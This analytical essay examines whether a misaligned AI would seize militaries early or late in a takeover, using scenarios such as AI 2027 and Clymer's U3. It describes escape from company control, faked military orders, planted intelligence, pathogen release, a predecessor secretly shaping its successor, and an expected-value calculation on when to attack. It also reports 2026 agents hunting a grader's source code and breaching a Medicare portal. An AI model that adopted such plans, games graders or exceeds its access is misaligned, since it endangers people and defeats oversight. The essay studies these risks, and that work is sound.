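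Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that in the 1980s the Soviet Union used an influential computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Soviet intelligence officers earned credit for sending in reports, so they filled the system with worthless information. Scharre points out that nobody has a good way to check such a system, because there are hardly any surprise nuclear attacks to test it on. A misaligned AI used for the same purpose could exaggerate a threat for years without anyone being able to prove it wrong.

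Scharre expects cyber operations to adopt AI fastest, because hacking already happens at machine speed and needs no fuel or spare parts. This is an exception to the idea that militaries will automate advice long before the use of force. A military hacking unit would give an AI tools for breaking into other systems, permission to use them and a reason to keep the work secret. The AI could not hold territory with these tools, but it could gain access to weapons or the companies that make them.

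### What competition and war would change

Scharre thinks success on the battlefield will decide how much militaries automate. Cavalry officers weren't enthusiastic about tanks, but armies that fought without them were at a disadvantage. Many US officers want people to approve every use of force. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked what they would do if a rival's machines made worse decisions but made them faster. A country in that situation might hand over control to machines against its own judgement.

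Missile defence shows how this could happen. A warship's crew can switch on an automatic mode that shoots down missiles arriving too fast for people to handle one by one. Scharre imagines automated fighting spreading gradually along a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side and people directing them like coaches from the sidelines. The fighting could escalate before anyone understood why, much as trading programs can crash a stock market in minutes. Exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but armies at war have no equivalent way to pause the fighting.

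Scharre nevertheless expects the shift to take decades. At the time of the interview, in October 2025, AI accounted for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. He and Steckler therefore disagree less than it first seems, since Steckler explains why adoption is slow in peacetime and Scharre explains why it is likely to continue anyway.

A total war against a country such as China would remove some of Steckler's barriers quickly. Political resistance would fade early, and the bureaucracy would speed up at about the same time. Officers would probably cling to familiar methods until they began losing. Testing would get faster, as it has in Ukraine, where approval for an uncrewed system once took one to two years and now takes as little as two weeks. Research would also get more money, though that might not solve the hardest technical problems.

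Factories and training would take longer. The United States limits the use of Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones there "literally 100 times more expensive". Units would also need new tactics, supply chains and ways to keep their drones from hitting friendly aircraft. To take an invented example, suppose a new autonomous weapon normally takes ten years to spread through the force: four for funding, approval and testing, and six for production and training. If war cut the first stage to six months and the second to four years, the weapon would still take four and a half years. A capable AI might shorten both stages further, but training soldiers and building factories would still take time.

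China would have less trouble with production, the industrial barrier that would be hardest for the United States to remove in a war. Chinese companies supply more than 80 percent of the world's drones and many of the parts that American manufacturers struggle to replace. China's armed forces may have their own cultural and political obstacles to automation, but an AI looking for a large automated arsenal might find one there first.

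Ukraine is the best evidence that even a desperate country may keep people in control. After years of war, it has mostly used AI to make piloted drones more effective. A $300 guidance module can help a drone reach its target after losing contact with its pilot, and AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But every system still needs at least one human pilot, and some need a whole crew. Ukraine's forces use about 9,000 drones a day, and the country trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

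That restraint depends partly on the limits of small drones, which can't carry much computing power or a large battery. Steckler expects larger aircraft to overcome these limits soon. One of them is the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed aircraft that Anduril is building to fly alongside fighters. Militaries may end up with many cheap drones flown by human pilots and far fewer powerful autonomous aircraft. A coup can succeed with a small force, so the few autonomous aircraft might matter more for takeover than the thousands of piloted drones.

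Steckler doubts that commanders will lose the authority to approve the use of force in the near future, but accepts that a war much larger and faster than any so far could change that. An AI seeking control of weapons would therefore have a reason to make leaders expect such a war.

### The case for militaries first

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that an AI with big enough goals will prepare for conflict whatever those goals are. If an AI wants to change something everywhere on Earth, or to go on existing indefinitely, its plans will eventually conflict with those of people, governments or other AIs, so it will look for ways to defeat them. Even an AI built to help people might reason this way, because it could not protect everyone from a hostile AI without having power everywhere. Turchin and Denkenberger compare these AIs to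 civilians who differ in peacetime but all wear the same uniform in a war.

The AI's possible enemies include its creators, who might switch it off; governments, which have most of the world's weapons; and other teams building AI, along with their systems. Turchin and Denkenberger suspect that stopping rival developers would be more urgent than disarming governments, because another AI could be a much harder opponent. They calculate that if 1,000 teams were each due to succeed at a random time in the same year, the first two would finish about eight hours apart. They concede that few AI teams are trying to build general AI. With five serious teams, the average gap would be about two months, which would still give the leading AI little time.

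A close race could lead an AI to turn to armed forces early. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that an AI without time to look for subtler plans would choose simple and brutal ones, such as provoking a nuclear war. If several AIs of similar strength developed slowly alongside one another, each would also have more reason to invest in destructive weapons. An AI far ahead of its rivals could use gentler methods.

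An AI that wanted to act quickly would have reason to seize existing weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy's suggestion that an AI would probably not build its own military infrastructure, because people would see it, and would more likely seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small, such as a biological weapon. The best argument for taking militaries first is that governments have already built arsenals, so an AI would not have to arouse suspicion by building one. But people would notice a failed attempt to seize nuclear weapons, and perhaps a successful one too.

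Even if AI tends to militarise, as Turchin and Denkenberger argue, it would not necessarily seek control of an army. They define militarisation as creating the means to kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiating, along with plans for using them, so an AI could militarise just by learning to hack a rival laboratory. Their argument also assumes that the AI's goals are nearly unlimited in space or time. An AI whose only goal was to finish a task by Friday would have little reason to prepare for war.

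Turchin and Denkenberger also give a good reason for an AI not to revolt early. An AI that turned on its creators would have to escape and improve itself while making new enemies. An AI whose owners wanted it to become powerful would face fewer obstacles, and those owners would probably be a military or people who thought like one. Once the AI and its owners had defeated everyone else, it could turn on them. So even the theory that AI naturally militarises implies that an AI would cooperate with a military early and use open force late.

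Defence ministries may bring about that cooperation themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger note that militaries rarely paid for fundamental research but moved quickly once it looked useful, as they did with nuclear physics, rockets and computers in the 1940s. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the United States and China each fear the other will let AI build weapons and robots first, perhaps enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. He thinks leaders in both countries would want a deal to slow down, but neither country could trust the other not to run a secret data centre. Unless the two countries can verify a deal, an AI may not need to do much to get into their armed forces.

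### The case for leaving them until last

Armed forces have full-time staff who look for attacks, networks cut off from the internet, backup headquarters and, in some countries, nuclear weapons. Unlike a bank, a military that finds an intruder may respond by firing missiles. Even a successful attack on one country's forces would warn all the others. For these reasons, and because of the crewed equipment that Steckler stresses, armed forces are a poor first target for an AI.

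Rather than taking over militaries first, a patient AI could build up its strength in the civilian economy, where a new factory would attract investment without provoking a military response. By the time it fought an army, it might have robots, allies and computers in many countries.

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 considers a coup in December 2027 but decides against it. The coup could plausibly succeed, but there is a risk that people might still manage to switch Agent-5 off. It prefers to give officials good advice, trade favours among them and gain power legally. Its successor puts off its attack until 2030, because each extra month of growth makes victory more certain.

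An AI that waits to attack, however, risks people discovering its aims, its company replacing it or a rival AI getting ahead. Suppose it has a 40 percent chance of winning if it attacks now and a 70 percent chance if it attacks in two years. If the combined risk of those setbacks is 20 percent a year, the AI has a 64 percent chance of lasting two years and a 45 percent chance of winning overall, so waiting is the better choice. If the risk is 30 percent a year, its overall chance from waiting falls to 34 percent, so attacking now is better. The two choices are equally good when the risk is about 24 percent a year. These figures are invented, but they show how the same AI might wait or attack early depending on how risky waiting is.

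AI companies often replace their models within months, so waiting could be very risky for an AI that expects its successor to have different goals. Agent-5's predecessor avoids this risk by secretly designing Agent-5 to serve the predecessor's goals. An AI that could not do this might have to act while it was still weak, when people would have a better chance of stopping it.

Strong defences are the usual reason given for expecting militaries to be taken last. They are a good reason to expect open force to come late, but hardly a reason to expect the same of covert influence. Guards and isolated networks make weapons hard to steal, but they don't keep out software that the military has bought and installed. An AI that already worked for a military supplier could reach a classified network through an ordinary contract.

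### How the scenarios order events

Few writers have described a takeover step by step, and those who have don't agree on the role of armed forces.

In *AI 2027*, the AI becomes a trusted adviser before it has an automated army. By the end of 2027, most senior American officials with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours a day. In 2028 it convinces the military that China is developing terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. American commanders set aside their discomfort about removing people from decisions. By the end of that year, new industrial zones are producing a million robots a month. After a sham peace deal, the AI releases a pathogen in 2030, and drones kill the few survivors, including sailors on submarines.

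In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, Clymer imagines an AI, U3, that is in much more of a hurry. U3 takes control of its company's data centres and then lets foreign spies steal a copy of it. It has powerful AI rivals, so it decides it can't wait for governments to put it in charge of their armed forces. It hires people to develop pathogens in laboratories they believe are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's. But submarine crews and sheltered pilots could survive the pathogens and destroy U3's bases, so it first tries to make the great powers weaken each other.

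U3 plants false intelligence in Washington and Beijing until each government expects an attack. It then imitates a commander's voice and orders an American warship near Taiwan to strike a Chinese base. The officer approves the strike after checking that the authentication codes match. The two countries use up most of their long-range conventional missiles within two weeks. Once the pathogens are spreading, U3 protects its bases with decoys and produces weapons faster than the surviving forces can replace theirs.

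Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where an AI called Sable gains power without needing to take over an army first. Sable escapes from its company, gathers money and computing power, and works through people who don't know what they are helping. It spreads an engineered virus that leaves people with cancer, and the survivors come to depend on AI for treatments and on robots for labour.

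Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt have described several paths to AI takeover in interviews instead of writing a single story. In a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman discussed an AI that first subverts the computers it runs on. It could then threaten people with biological weapons, offer technology to human allies, or turn robotic forces against the people who built them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Greenblatt discussed an AI that escapes its company's control early and one that waits until people have built many robots.

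| Scenario | Is the military automated? | When the AI gets to the military | Decisive move |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Yes, from 2028 | After it has become officials' trusted adviser | A pathogen, with drones killing survivors |
| Clymer | Not enough for the AI to rely on | After it has subverted its company, but before it releases pathogens | Pathogens, after a war that weakens both great powers |
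| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not a necessary step | No separate step | A virus that makes people depend on AI and robots |
| Shulman | On some paths | After it has subverted its own computers | A biological threat, an alliance with people or a robot coup |
| Greenblatt | On the patient path | After people have built many robots | An early escape or a late robot coup |

In all three full stories, the AI escapes its own company's control before it moves against anyone else, and none begins with a battle against an intact army. This order makes sense because the company can inspect, retrain or delete the AI, whereas the army may not yet know that anything is wrong. But if the company already supplies the armed forces, an AI that subverts the company could gain covert influence over both at almost the same time.

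Removing military automation would change these stories by very different amounts. Without it, the AI in *AI 2027* would still have its pathogen and its civilian robots, but for at least two years soldiers could stop the industrial zones if their leaders ordered it. Clymer's story would change very little, because U3 gets human crews to do the fighting, and Yudkowsky and Soares's would hardly change at all.

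Clymer's plot depends on several strokes of luck, however. The story says U3 broke into military communications easily, but doesn't explain how it got the right authentication codes. The plot also needs a false order to start a major war before anyone works out what happened. People sometimes stop in time. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because a real attack would have been much larger. Clymer allows for some of this caution, since officials in the story become suspicious enough to avoid the nuclear war U3 had hoped for.

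The scenarios are better evidence that an order of events is conceivable than that it is likely. Clymer calls the story a worst nightmare rather than a prediction, and *AI 2027* compares its task to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. Clymer also thanks Kokotajlo and Greenblatt for conversations that inspired the story, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

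The most useful difference between the two detailed scenarios is how each AI deals with its rivals. U3 has several strong rivals and attacks within months. The American AI in *AI 2027* has one main rival, makes a deal with it and then has years to build. This fits Turchin and Denkenberger's argument that competition makes an AI more violent. It also means having many competing AIs, a commonly suggested safeguard, might make an attack happen sooner but less likely to succeed.

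### What agents reached in 2026

The AI agents that broke out of their limits in 2026 didn't target armed forces. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* reports that 97 of 100 sampled agents at Hugging Face were seeking the grader's source code or information about it. In June, another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

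These targets are almost no evidence of what a misaligned AI would want from a military. The agents at Hugging Face dropped leads that didn't help with their test. If they had thought the grader was on a defence ministry's computers, they might have attacked those instead. Governments also have good reasons to keep quiet about intrusions into military networks, so few would probably become public even if they were common.
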